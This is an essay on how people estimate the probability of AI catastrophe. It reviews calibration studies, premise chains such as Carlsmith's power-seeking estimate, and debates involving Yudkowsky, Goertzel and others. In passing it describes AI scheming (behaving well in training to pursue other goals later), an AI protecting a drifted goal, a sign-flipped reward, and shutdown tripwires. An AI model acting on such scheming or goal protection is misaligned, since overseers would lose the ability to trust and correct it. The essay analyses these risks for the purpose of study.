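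A version of this dispute continues over present-day AI training. According to the counting argument, a trained AI will probably scheme, meaning that it will behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, because so many different goals would lead it to do so. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that the counting argument fails if the indifference principle is invalid. In her view, the most plausible way to save the argument is to assume that an AI has real goals beyond its patterns of behavior, and to apply indifference only to the most basic facts that explain an outcome. This is close to what Yudkowsky demanded of the Australian.

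Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect scheming, but it doesn't show that the AI is safe. Anyone who concludes that scheming is very unlikely needs a reason for that too.

### How often the truth is a surprise

An AI developer who hasn't calculated the probability of success could still estimate it by feeling. Yudkowsky thought such numbers bear "essentially no relation to reality". He cited experiments in which people give a low and a high figure for some quantity, chosen so that they are 98% sure the truth lies between them. If they are well calibrated, the truth will fall outside the range only 2% of the time, but he wrote that this happens between 30% and 60% of the time, most commonly 45%.

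The figures come from research that began long before the AGI debates. In 1969, Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* described experiments of this kind, mostly with students at Harvard Business School. In one example, students estimated what proportion of those answering preferred bourbon to Scotch. Each student gave a low value that they thought the truth had only a 1% chance of falling below, a high value that they thought it had only a 1% chance of exceeding, and several values in between. In one group, the truth fell outside the extreme values 46% of the time.

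*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed this experiment and many similar ones. It reported that the true value fell outside people's ranges 20% to 50% of the time, when it should have done so 2% of the time. The range Yudkowsky gives for this error rate is somewhat too high, but his main point is right.

| Task | Surprises if well calibrated | Surprises observed |
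|---|---|---|
| One of Alpert and Raiffa's groups, 98% range | 2% | 46% |
| Another of their groups, 99.8% range | 0.2% | 40% |
| Two more of their groups, before training | 2% | 39% |
| The same two groups, after training | 2% | 23% |
| Quantities such as the consumer price index, with past data supplied | 2% | 42% |
| Weather forecasters, tomorrow's high temperature, 75% range | 25% | 21% and 27% in two experiments |

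Asking people to be more certain hardly helped. The group that gave 99.8% ranges should have had a tenth as many surprises as the group that gave 98% ranges, but had nearly as many. In the experiment that supplied past data, subjects could have avoided every surprise on 11 of the 14 questions by copying the lowest and highest past values from the sheet they were given.

A common explanation, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is that people start with a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. Yudkowsky was urging everyone in the transhumanist community to read their work.

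But his conclusion goes further than the evidence. Several of the studies found that people gave wider ranges for the quantities they were more wrong about, so even their bad estimates contained some information about how much they knew.

The wording of a question also matters. In one experiment, some people set the ends of their own 98% ranges, and the truth fell outside those ranges 34% of the time. Others were given particular values and estimated how likely the truth was to be above them (for example, how likely it was that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973). The truth fell outside their implied 98% ranges only 5% of the time. "How likely is this AI to be friendly?" looks more like the second kind of question, so the 45% figure does not automatically apply to it.

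A 1981 summary of the same line of research, which Daily Speculations reposted as *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), reports that people are usually overconfident on direct questions too, and more so as the task gets harder. Predicting the future of AGI is presumably among the hardest tasks.

Practice can help people state more accurate probabilities. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought experience might explain why weather forecasters often do well, since they state probabilities every day and soon find out what happened. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues tested less than an hour of training in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments on world politics. Training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

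Political forecasters can learn which of their predictions came true, but the AGI debaters had no such feedback. They were also predicting decades ahead. In a simulated factory that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, players were surprised 7% of the time when they predicted one simulated day ahead and 32% of the time at three days ahead.

Someone who gives a design a 99.99% chance of being friendly needs to allow for overconfidence, and so does someone who gives it a 0.01% chance. Overconfidence is a more serious problem for both than for someone who says 30%, because they leave so little room for error. Yudkowsky's own verdict on Novamente, a year after his reply to Goertzel, left no room for error. He had explained why he expected unfriendly behavior, but he hadn't calculated a probability, and the research he cited gives reason to discount his certainty too.

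### Deciding without a calculation

Yudkowsky concluded that without a calculation "you DO NOT KNOW the probability and that is all there is to it". A Bayesian treats all probabilities as degrees of belief, which people can have without a formula, and can reply that there may be no such probability to know. Lichtenstein and colleagues explain that, on this view, a probability expresses "a purely internal state", and no correct value exists in the world to compare it with.

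Governments have to make policy based on beliefs about unique events, such as whether Greece will leave the eurozone or Iran will comply with a nuclear agreement, before they know what will happen. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, have doubted whether a unique event can have a probability at all. But a government that refuses to state a probability still has to choose a policy, and its choice will make sense for some probabilities and not for others.

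This reply shows that people need credences, but not that their credences are any good. A bad credence can lead to a bad decision, and Lichtenstein and colleagues give a medical example. A doctor must choose between treatments for two conditions, A and B, and the treatment for A is better if the chance of A is at least 40%. The doctor says 45%, but a well-calibrated doctor would have said 35%. This error of ten percentage points gives the patient the wrong treatment. An error of the same size would not have changed the treatment if the doctor had said 90% instead of 80%.

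Lichtenstein and colleagues cite work showing that in most real decisions, fairly large errors do little harm. They make an exception for decisions with enormous stakes, such as those about nuclear safety. Decisions about AGI are also exceptions if the debaters were even roughly right about the stakes.

An uncalculated probability can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Someone deciding whether to study AI risk may only need to know whether the risk is more than about 1%. Goertzel's plan requires much more, because multiplying 20% over twenty AIs gives a useful answer only if the 20% is roughly right and the failures are roughly independent. A person's feeling about one design doesn't support either assumption.

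Yudkowsky later used a probability for the less demanding purpose of deciding whether the subject deserved attention. In 2011 he told Greg Egan that he put the odds at 10%, and added that if a good argument put them under 1%, he would drop the subject until more realistic dangers had been dealt with. He hadn't calculated the 10%, so he was less strict than his 2004 rule required. But he needed only a rough lower limit, and he refused to give a date because he had no logical way of knowing one.

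Others also wanted people to use numbers without trusting them too much. In July 2010 the futurist Michael Anissimov told a mailing list to "stop taking the numbers so damn seriously" and to think in subjective probability distributions. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a post that quoted him, criticized SIAI's warnings as not compelling without further support. A distribution expresses more doubt than a single figure, and the Beta calculation shows how much that doubt can matter, but the distribution's shape is still a guess.

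### Expert forecasts of AI risk

Organizations now collect such probabilities from many people at once. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups read each other's arguments over several months, but their final medians still differed by about a factor of eight.

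In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-term predictions with what had happened. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For example, the experts had given an 8.6% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given 2.3%. An AI did so that July. Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the short-term questions, so the results don't show which of them to believe about extinction.

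Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from, which leaves only personal judgment. They also doubt that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions carries over to very rare events. Suppose a forecaster says 1% whenever the real chance is 1 in 10,000. If none of 100 such events happens, the record wouldn't expose the error, because events with a true 1% chance would give the same result 37% of the time.

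They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. This is good advice for cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report dangerous failures, which would be worth the cost whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. It is less helpful for an expensive measure that is worth the cost only if the risk is above 1%. Such a measure would be justified on the experts' median estimate but not on the superforecasters', and a government that ignores both estimates still has to decide whether to adopt it.

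## Estimates built from chains of premises

Someone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by splitting the prediction into smaller claims, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying. A person can find every one of these premises probable and still doubt the conclusion. If a catastrophe requires six things to be true and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each has a 70% chance, it is about 12%.

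The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. For two premises, A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Someone estimating the probability of the last of six premises should assume the other five are true, including any they doubted. People who estimate each premise in isolation and then multiply the probabilities can get a badly wrong answer.

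| Chance of each of six premises | Lowest possible chance of all six | If independent | Highest possible chance of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 70% | 0% | 12% | 70% |

The highest figures apply if the premises are either all true or all false, which might be the case if they all depend on one theory of intelligence.

Even a correct product covers only one route to the conclusion. Multiplying the chance that a burglar has a ladder by the chance that an upstairs window is open gives the risk of a burglary by ladder, but leaves out the risk that he comes in through the front door.

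### Goertzel's four premises

In October 2010, commenters on Ben Goertzel's blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it didn't kill everybody. He answered with *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. The Scary Idea is that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he didn't think anyone had shown that this was likely. He reconstructed the argument for the Scary Idea as having four premises.

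| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though he wasn't convinced |
| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little respect for them | Doubtful: human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seem fairly robust |
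| Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping them | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that level will be somewhat gradual |
| A hard takeoff from a design that isn't provably Friendly is highly likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist | Unknown: it probably depends on features of the AGI that experiments will identify |

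The argument from these four premises has two uncertain steps, a hard takeoff and then a bad outcome given the takeoff. The claims about random minds and fragile values are reasons to believe that a hard takeoff would end badly, so multiplying all four probabilities would count some of the same doubts twice.

As Goertzel worded them, the premises don't show that disaster is "highly likely", because they make a hard takeoff only "fairly likely". If that means 60%, the chance of disaster from a hard takeoff is at most 60%, even if every hard takeoff is fatal. To justify "highly likely", a defender of the Scary Idea needs more confidence in a hard takeoff or an argument that slower growth would also end badly.

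Goertzel himself was more worried that nasty people would use early AGIs for massive destruction, or would hurry to build a superhuman AGI that then did harm on its own. He reasonably considered this a different risk from the Scary Idea, but it still adds to the chance of disaster. His doubts about the four premises are good reasons to reject the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but they don't show that the total risk is low.

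### Bacteria and comparative advantage

Goertzel suggested that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that makes a mind reluctant to squash others, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader went further and argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AGI that destroyed humanity would give up endless opportunities to cooperate. Others asked this reader how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium, and pointed to human psychopaths as counterexamples.

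Under the law of comparative advantage, a person who is better than their neighbor at everything can still gain by trading with them, because nobody has time to do everything. One commenter then suggested that the same might be true of an AGI and humans. Vladimir Nesov replied that the law shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them. An AGI might also be able to turn people into something more efficient, and if that took few resources, it would be the AGI's best option.

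Nesov's reply is a good answer to anyone who is sure that self-interest would make an AGI peaceful, but it doesn't show how likely people are to build an AGI that would treat humans as raw material. Similarly, the existence of psychopaths proves that a mind can be intelligent without empathy but doesn't show how common such minds would be among AGIs.

Another reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood the premise about fragile values. This reader saw a greater danger in programmers underestimating how complex human values are and settling for something hacky than in roughly human values drifting. If so, the history of human values is not very relevant, because values can survive centuries of change among people who already have them and still be hard to put into a machine.

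Goertzel (2015), in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, made much the same complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thought their arguments had some logical foundation, but that people often discussed them as if they showed that disaster was likely rather than merely possible.

### Asking for the formula

On 1 November 2010, Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, published *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. Kruel quoted Michael Anissimov's advice to think in subjective distributions, and asked SIAI for the distributions themselves and an explanation of how anyone had arrived at them.

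He wanted the calculation to cover the chances of gradual growth and of an intelligence explosion, and the chances that an AI would be friendly, unfriendly, or unable to make decisions. He also wanted it to cover whether superhuman intelligence is dangerous without other technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, and whether slowing AI research would do harm. He offered two models: Robin Hanson's estimate for the argument that we live in a simulation, and the case for asteroid deflection made by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok.

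One commenter replied that no such mathematics existed. People who broke the question into small pieces would still have to guess the probability of each one, probably to no better than an order of magnitude. The commenter suspected that SIAI didn't publish numbers because they would only give its critics something to attack. Kruel answered that he wanted formulas with variables, so that readers could put in their own values. He wasn't asking for probabilities that could survive peer review.

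The request for a formula is modest, and a formula would be useful even if all its numbers were bad. Two people who disagreed only about the chance of a hard takeoff could stop arguing about human values. They might instead argue about how AGI would develop, as commenters in the same thread did. One said that a hard takeoff depends on whether the difficulty of AGI is front-loaded, so that progress becomes much easier after the first working prototype, and thought that the history of invention supports this. Others replied that prototypes usually accomplish little and need decades of improvement. Another commenter said that the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk would have been different if airplanes were as good at designing airplanes as they are at flying.

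Another commenter recalled Bostrom's estimates as roughly a 50% chance of AI by 2100 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, which multiply to 10%. Goertzel had named Bostrom as someone who didn't accept the Scary Idea, and 20% is well below the Scary Idea's "highly likely". But Bostrom's figure, if the commenter remembered it correctly, presumably includes cases in which the builders have a theory of Friendliness, so it doesn't estimate quite the same thing.

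Goertzel expected a formal version of the argument to produce a probability distribution so broad that it would support almost no confident conclusions. People could not then claim that AGI without a provably Friendly design would almost certainly end badly, or that it almost certainly wouldn't. A calculation supports this view. If the chance of a hard takeoff and the chance that it ends badly could each be anywhere from 10% to 90%, their product could be anywhere from 1% to 81%.

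### A medium probability of success

The same problem arises for optimistic predictions. In 2013, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* asked what supported Yudkowsky's past claims about MIRI's chances, and how he defined success. Yudkowsky answered that the most obvious kind of success was building a Friendly AI, and that nobody else seemed to be doing similar work.

A reader called Furcas replied that this did not raise the probability to "medium", because MIRI had to solve an extremely hard problem, get it right at the first attempt, and finish before anyone completed an unsafe AGI. Being 80% of the way there would be worthless if everyone died first. Yet Furcas also thought that if the future turned out well, there was a good chance, "Maybe 50%", that MIRI's work would prove to have been valuable.

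Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, strongly disagreed with this combination of views. He thought people could restrain AIs that were not vastly superhuman and put them to work on safety, because their designers could alter their motives, test copies of them, and read their internal states. If 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in less than 50 years, he argued, 100 to 500 such AIs running 1,200 times as fast should solve it in under a month. (The speedup alone turns 50 years into about 15 days.) He also thought much of the AI community might join in as AGI came closer, and could solve in a fraction of the time what would take a small group decades.

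Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that these AIs would be much help. He thought an AI might be a powerful planner and still be unable to solve the philosophical problems he considered part of Friendly AI. He also objected that people would have very little time to check 50 years' worth of work done in a month. Shulman agreed that the plan was risky, but it needed only a reasonable chance of success to support his argument against the belief that humanity was doomed unless MIRI succeeded.

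Shulman's criticism depends on the correlation between MIRI's chances and everyone else's. As an illustration, suppose the problem is equally likely to be manageable or very hard. If it is manageable, a small team has a 40% chance of solving it and the rest of the world has an 80% chance. If it is very hard, their chances are 1% and 3%. The team makes the difference only if it succeeds and everyone else fails. The chance of that is 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%, if the problem is manageable, and 0.01 × 0.97, or about 1%, if it is very hard, which averages to about 4.5%. Someone who ignored the correlation would multiply the team's average chance of success, 20.5%, by the others' average chance of failure, 58.5%, and get about 12%.

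Shulman himself thought that MIRI's existence had reduced the risk by less than 10 percentage points, which he still considered well worth funding.

Another reader, Rain, gave MIRI about a 10% chance but admitted being unable to break the number down. Peter Wildeford tried to put Rain's reasoning into premises: superintelligence will almost certainly have a dramatic effect on the future, people can change that effect by working on superintelligence, and MIRI is one of the few groups doing so. The conclusion was that MIRI will have a dramatic effect on the future. Wildeford rejected it because work on superintelligence doesn't necessarily change the outcome in a controlled way. Wei Dai went further and argued that some of MIRI's research could make things worse by bringing AGI closer. Writing out the premises makes it easy to see that the argument has no premise about whether the work helps.

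Yudkowsky gave no calculation. He said he didn't know how to estimate such probabilities, and added, "We can work out what the probability of success was after we have succeeded." But one success wouldn't reveal the probability. He also argued that donors could compare organizations by how plausibly each might help, without absolute numbers. Such comparisons are a reasonable way to choose a charity, but they don't justify calling anyone's chances "medium".

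Supporters of MIRI's plan did not all expect the same future. At the 2013 strategy meeting recorded by Open Philanthropy, a speaker explaining the institute's choices said that Yudkowsky concentrated more probability on certain developments than he did, and that his own reasons for favoring technical research were somewhat different. A plan that makes sense in several possible futures depends less on any one chain of premises being correct.

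### Routes to disaster and routes to safety

Furcas treated success as requiring a series of conditions that must all hold, while Shulman listed several ways to succeed. The estimate depends heavily on which outcome is assumed to require every condition. If disaster requires six independent conditions that each have a 70% chance of holding, the chance of disaster is 12%, but if safety requires six such conditions, the chance of disaster is 88%.

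In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued that safety requires many things to go right. The state of the world has to allow people to use AGI well, researchers have to solve the technical problems, and the organization that builds the AGI has to make good decisions internally. A failure in any of these could be enough for ruin.

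Soares's argument has the same weaknesses as a chain of premises leading to disaster. If each requirement has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 12.5%. But a world that takes the danger seriously would probably fund more technical work and watch AI companies more closely, so the requirements are more likely to be met together. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 50%. His argument also depends on each requirement being necessary, and one of them may not be if the technical problem turns out to be easy.

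People who list ways for things to go wrong can easily forget that the ways overlap. Suppose there are six routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance.

| How the routes are related | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 60% |
| They are independent | 47% |
| All need a hard takeoff, which has a 20% chance, and are independent once it happens | 20% |
| They all happen together or not at all | 10% |

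Adding the six chances to get a 60% risk assumes that no two of the events can happen together. A longer list adds little support if every item on it depends on the same hard takeoff.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky called the opposite mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone making it divides an event into many stages, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies these together, which makes the event look very unlikely. He thought this goes wrong because people forget to assume the earlier stages succeeded when estimating the later ones, hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, and leave out other ways the event could happen.

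His example was an August 2015 prediction by the forecaster Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to roughly 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so 50% is likely to be too low for the fifth. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver later acknowledged that his early estimates had been educated guesses rather than the output of a statistical model.

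Breaking predictions into stages can still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. Most preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles (a 48% chance) to a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles (a 52% chance). They overrated the outcome that needed every draw to succeed and underrated the one that needed only one success. Multiplying the stages' probabilities corrects this error when the stages are like draws from a bag.

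People also tend to forget whatever isn't on the list in front of them. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. When the researchers split one cause into two, people gave the pieces a higher total probability than the whole. So a detailed list of causes can make disaster look too likely, and a chain that covers only one route to disaster can make it look too unlikely.

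In 2010 a group from LessWrong's Southern California meetups told Kruel that they were building a fault tree for existential risks, particularly unfriendly AI, that would let anyone enter their own probabilities. A fault tree suits the problem better than a single chain because it can represent both steps that must all occur and alternative routes to the same failure, but someone still has to think of all the branches.

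### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, came much closer to what Kruel had asked for. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. It assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

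| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
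| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. This estimate excludes anything that happens after 2070 and catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause, so it does not cover the total risk from AI.

In December 2021 Carlsmith published a set of reviews, and many of the reviewers gave their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad's came to 0.00002%, Neel Nanda's to 9%, Daniel Kokotajlo's to 65%, and Soares's to at least 77%. The highest is almost four million times the lowest, though all the reviewers considered the same premises. Six premises at about 8% each would give Thorstad's result, six at 61% would give Carlsmith's, and six at about 96% would give Soares's. Multiplying turns a moderate disagreement about each premise into a huge disagreement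 about the conclusion. But giving a probability for each premise also helps readers find the source of the disagreement, which is hard to do when two people give only their final estimates of 5% and 77%.

By May 2022 Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase. Even if he had become certain that people would be able to build such systems by 2070, the product would have risen only to 7.9% with the other numbers unchanged. He must also have become more worried about at least one of the later premises, which are harder to check by watching AI improve.

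The probabilities are conditional, so a reader who changes one may need to change others. Suppose someone becomes 95% sure, instead of 40%, that safe systems are much harder to build. Changing only that number raises the result from 5% to 12%. But if the reason is that training often gives AIs hidden ambitions, damaging attempts to gain power also become more likely, and perhaps harder to stop. Raising those two probabilities to 90% and 70% as well brings the result to about 30%.

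## Comparisons with very improbable events

Someone can also express near certainty by comparing an outcome to an absurd event, without multiplying any premises. If a person says that a kind AGI is about as likely to turn violent as a man is to sprout an extra limb, listeners take the chance to be one in a billion or far less, even though the speaker gave no number.

People in the Friendly AI debate used such comparisons to argue that two events are improbable for the same reason, simply to express how sure they were, or to ridicule. Only the arguments gave listeners a reason to share the speaker's confidence.

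### Arms, leaves and phone books

In 2011 Loosemore argued that random damage was about as unlikely to make his AGI violent as a cosmic ray was to give someone a third arm, which he called "a ridiculously unlikely event". His reason was that many constraints would hold the AGI's kind motives in place.

He had used a different comparison in October 2005, in a passage that Wilson quoted and answered on SL4. He wrote that asking for a proof about an AGI's behavior was like asking someone to prove that no tree could ever evolve naturally with a red smiley face on every leaf. He meant that proof was the wrong tool for such questions, not that an unfriendly AGI was as improbable as the tree. The example shows that people can be almost certain of something they can't prove, but their certainty about the tree comes from knowing a good deal about how plants evolve, and nobody knew nearly as much about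 AGIs.

Wilson replied that an AGI suitable for formal verification would resemble software more than an organism. When Loosemore protested that he hadn't said that, Wilson answered that his assertion implied it. Wilson had a point, since engineers can design a program, unlike a wild tree, to be easier to check.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a reader who thought that great intelligence requires empathy suggested reasons why an AGI might cooperate with people. A critic compared this reader to a murder investigator who picks a name at random from the phone book and says that nobody has ruled the man out. When others point out that nothing connects the man to the murder, the investigator replies that he has called the man, who has no alibi.

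Suppose the book lists 100,000 people, including the murderer, and half of the innocent ones have no alibi. Learning that the man has no alibi then raises the chance that he did it from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50,000. The reader agreed it was useful to hear that he had not given enough evidence for singling out his hypothesis, but he blamed poor communication rather than poor reasoning.

The critic was right that a hypothesis doesn't become likely because nobody has refuted it. But the comparison is much less useful for judging the odds of a friendly AGI. The man in the phone book is an unlikely suspect because the investigator chose him at random from a very long list, while the builders of an AGI don't choose its motives at random. Pessimists can also make the investigator's mistake if they settle on one particular catastrophe. They avoid it if they predict only that the AGI will have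 some unfriendly motive, which is like betting that the murderer is somebody else in the book. That bet is safe only if friendliness is no more likely than each of the many other motives an AGI could have.

In a LessWrong exchange in 2010, a critic of SIAI asked how its warnings differed from a claim that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would "go FOOM", the site's slang for an intelligence explosion. The critic was sure that somebody like Yudkowsky could write a thousand posts about such a disaster. The comparison was partly ridicule, but it got a serious answer. Physicists understand particle collisions far better than anyone understands intelligence, and nature produces collisions at much higher energies than the LHC does. Nobody had observed an engineered mind of human intelligence with access to its own source code. The reasons for trusting the collider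 don't apply to AGI, so the collider's safety is not evidence that AGI is either safe or dangerous.

Other comparisons expressed an attitude. In his 2011 call with Karnofsky, Tallinn said that a double-digit chance of dying in an AGI disaster gave him a different mindset, like that of someone with a terminal disease. This showed how seriously he took the number but wasn't evidence for it. In the same call, Karnofsky used a comparison to argue against Tallinn's suggestion of developing "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it departed from expected behavior. He compared this to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before computers existed. The designers of the tripwires, like those of such an early Facebook, would know too little about the system their product had to work with. Tallinn granted the point but thought the stakes justified trying.

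### Finding the shared mechanism

A listener can test a comparison offered as an argument by asking what makes the absurd event improbable and whether the same is true of the AI.

Physical near-impossibilities are a useful first comparison because physicists can explain why their probabilities are so small. If a box contains 100 molecules of air, and each is equally likely to be in either half, the chance that all of them are in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An ordinary room contains more than 10²⁶ molecules, so the chance that all of its air will be in one half is far smaller. These probabilities are so small because the molecules move almost independently. An AI developer who claims similar odds has to show that a disaster would also require a great many independent events.

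Loosemore's comparison has this problem, because his constraints may not fail independently. It also compares events that may require very different amounts of change. To produce a working third arm, the cosmic ray would have to create a complicated new structure, with bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels in the right arrangement. An AGI might turn violent without any such addition, because it has to know what hurts people in order to help them, and a small fault could change how it uses that knowledge. Similarly, some brain injuries make people more aggressive.

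Loosemore could reply that such injuries release aggression that is already there, and that his AGI wouldn't have any. But a machine can behave badly without an aggressive module. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model on human preferences when a coding error reversed the sign of its reward. The model learned to write the kind of text that people had rated worst, and the researchers didn't notice until training had finished because they were asleep. Loosemore's design had no single reward for an error to reverse, which is a good reason to think his AGI would be safer than this model. The comparison with a third arm adds only a vivid image to that reason.

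In an SL4 exchange about supergoal stability, one participant compared an AI's goals to the weather. Heuristic arguments about the stability of weather systems had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. The participant suspected that the real study of stable goals would begin only when people could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Another participant asked in reply whether a complex nonlinear system was the right way to think about an intelligent being that makes choices.

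Unlike a storm, an AI might notice that its goal is drifting and correct itself. But if the goal has already changed, the AI may protect the new one instead.

In *What about the Singularity?*, BJK (2006) wrote that people in 2050 might laugh at fears about superintelligence, as people now laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who thought the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. BJK added, "But perhaps not." The physicists settled their question by calculating that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire could not spread. Anyone using this story to dismiss the danger of AGI would have needed a similar calculation, which nobody had.

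### When the argument may be wrong

Even when two events share a mechanism, a person may have misunderstood it. This is model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or calculation behind a probability is itself wrong. If E is the event and M means that the argument is sound, then

P(E) = P(E|M) × P(M) + P(E|not M) × P(not M)

Suppose an argument shows that the chance of disaster is 10⁻³⁰. Someone is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and would give disaster a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall chance is

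10⁻³⁰ × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of this comes from the second half of the sum, so making the first number even smaller doesn't help.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Chance of disaster if it isn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁰ | 99% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 99.99% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
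| 10⁻³⁰ | 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 99% | 50% | 10.4% |

In the last row, the original estimate was already fairly high, and doubt about the argument barely changes it.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) developed this idea for risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. In its example, a report's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. The reader should then put the overall risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

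Another comparison is with reports that call a catastrophe impossible. Such a report shows only that the risk is zero if its argument is correct. The same applies to a proof of Friendliness, which may be wrong, as *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* noted.

Ord and colleagues looked for rough evidence of how often arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical papers, about 6 in 100,000 had been retracted, but under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher still. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, roughly 1% to 2% of doses were wrong. One study of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

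These figures come from medicine and other fields far from AGI, and most of the errors were probably minor. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that any argument about a new kind of machine has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious flaw.

The three researchers separated an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include, where they are and how fast they are moving, and the calculation works out their paths. The chance that all three are good enough is

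P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculation)

If an argument depends on three independent parts, each with a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 97% chance of being correct. Model errors can be serious even in physics. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the yield.

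A calculation error in a search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Tests of a young AI can miss faults in the same way.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. But it raises an extremely low estimate, because nearly every alternative is higher, and similarly lowers an extremely high one.

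An overlooked possibility can quickly change an estimate. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter dismissed the danger of a hard takeoff, partly because they thought an AI would have to keep doubling its hardware. Two days later, they had thought of a way for a small software change to improve performance by several orders of magnitude. They now gave a 30% chance that at least one of the first couple dozen takeoffs would be hard, a 10% chance that a hard one would lack adequate safeguards, and a 10% chance that it would then go rogue. Multiplied together, these gave 0.3%, which the commenter called "completely unacceptable". These numbers are guesses too, but the commenter's first view had not accounted for such a large improvement from software alone.

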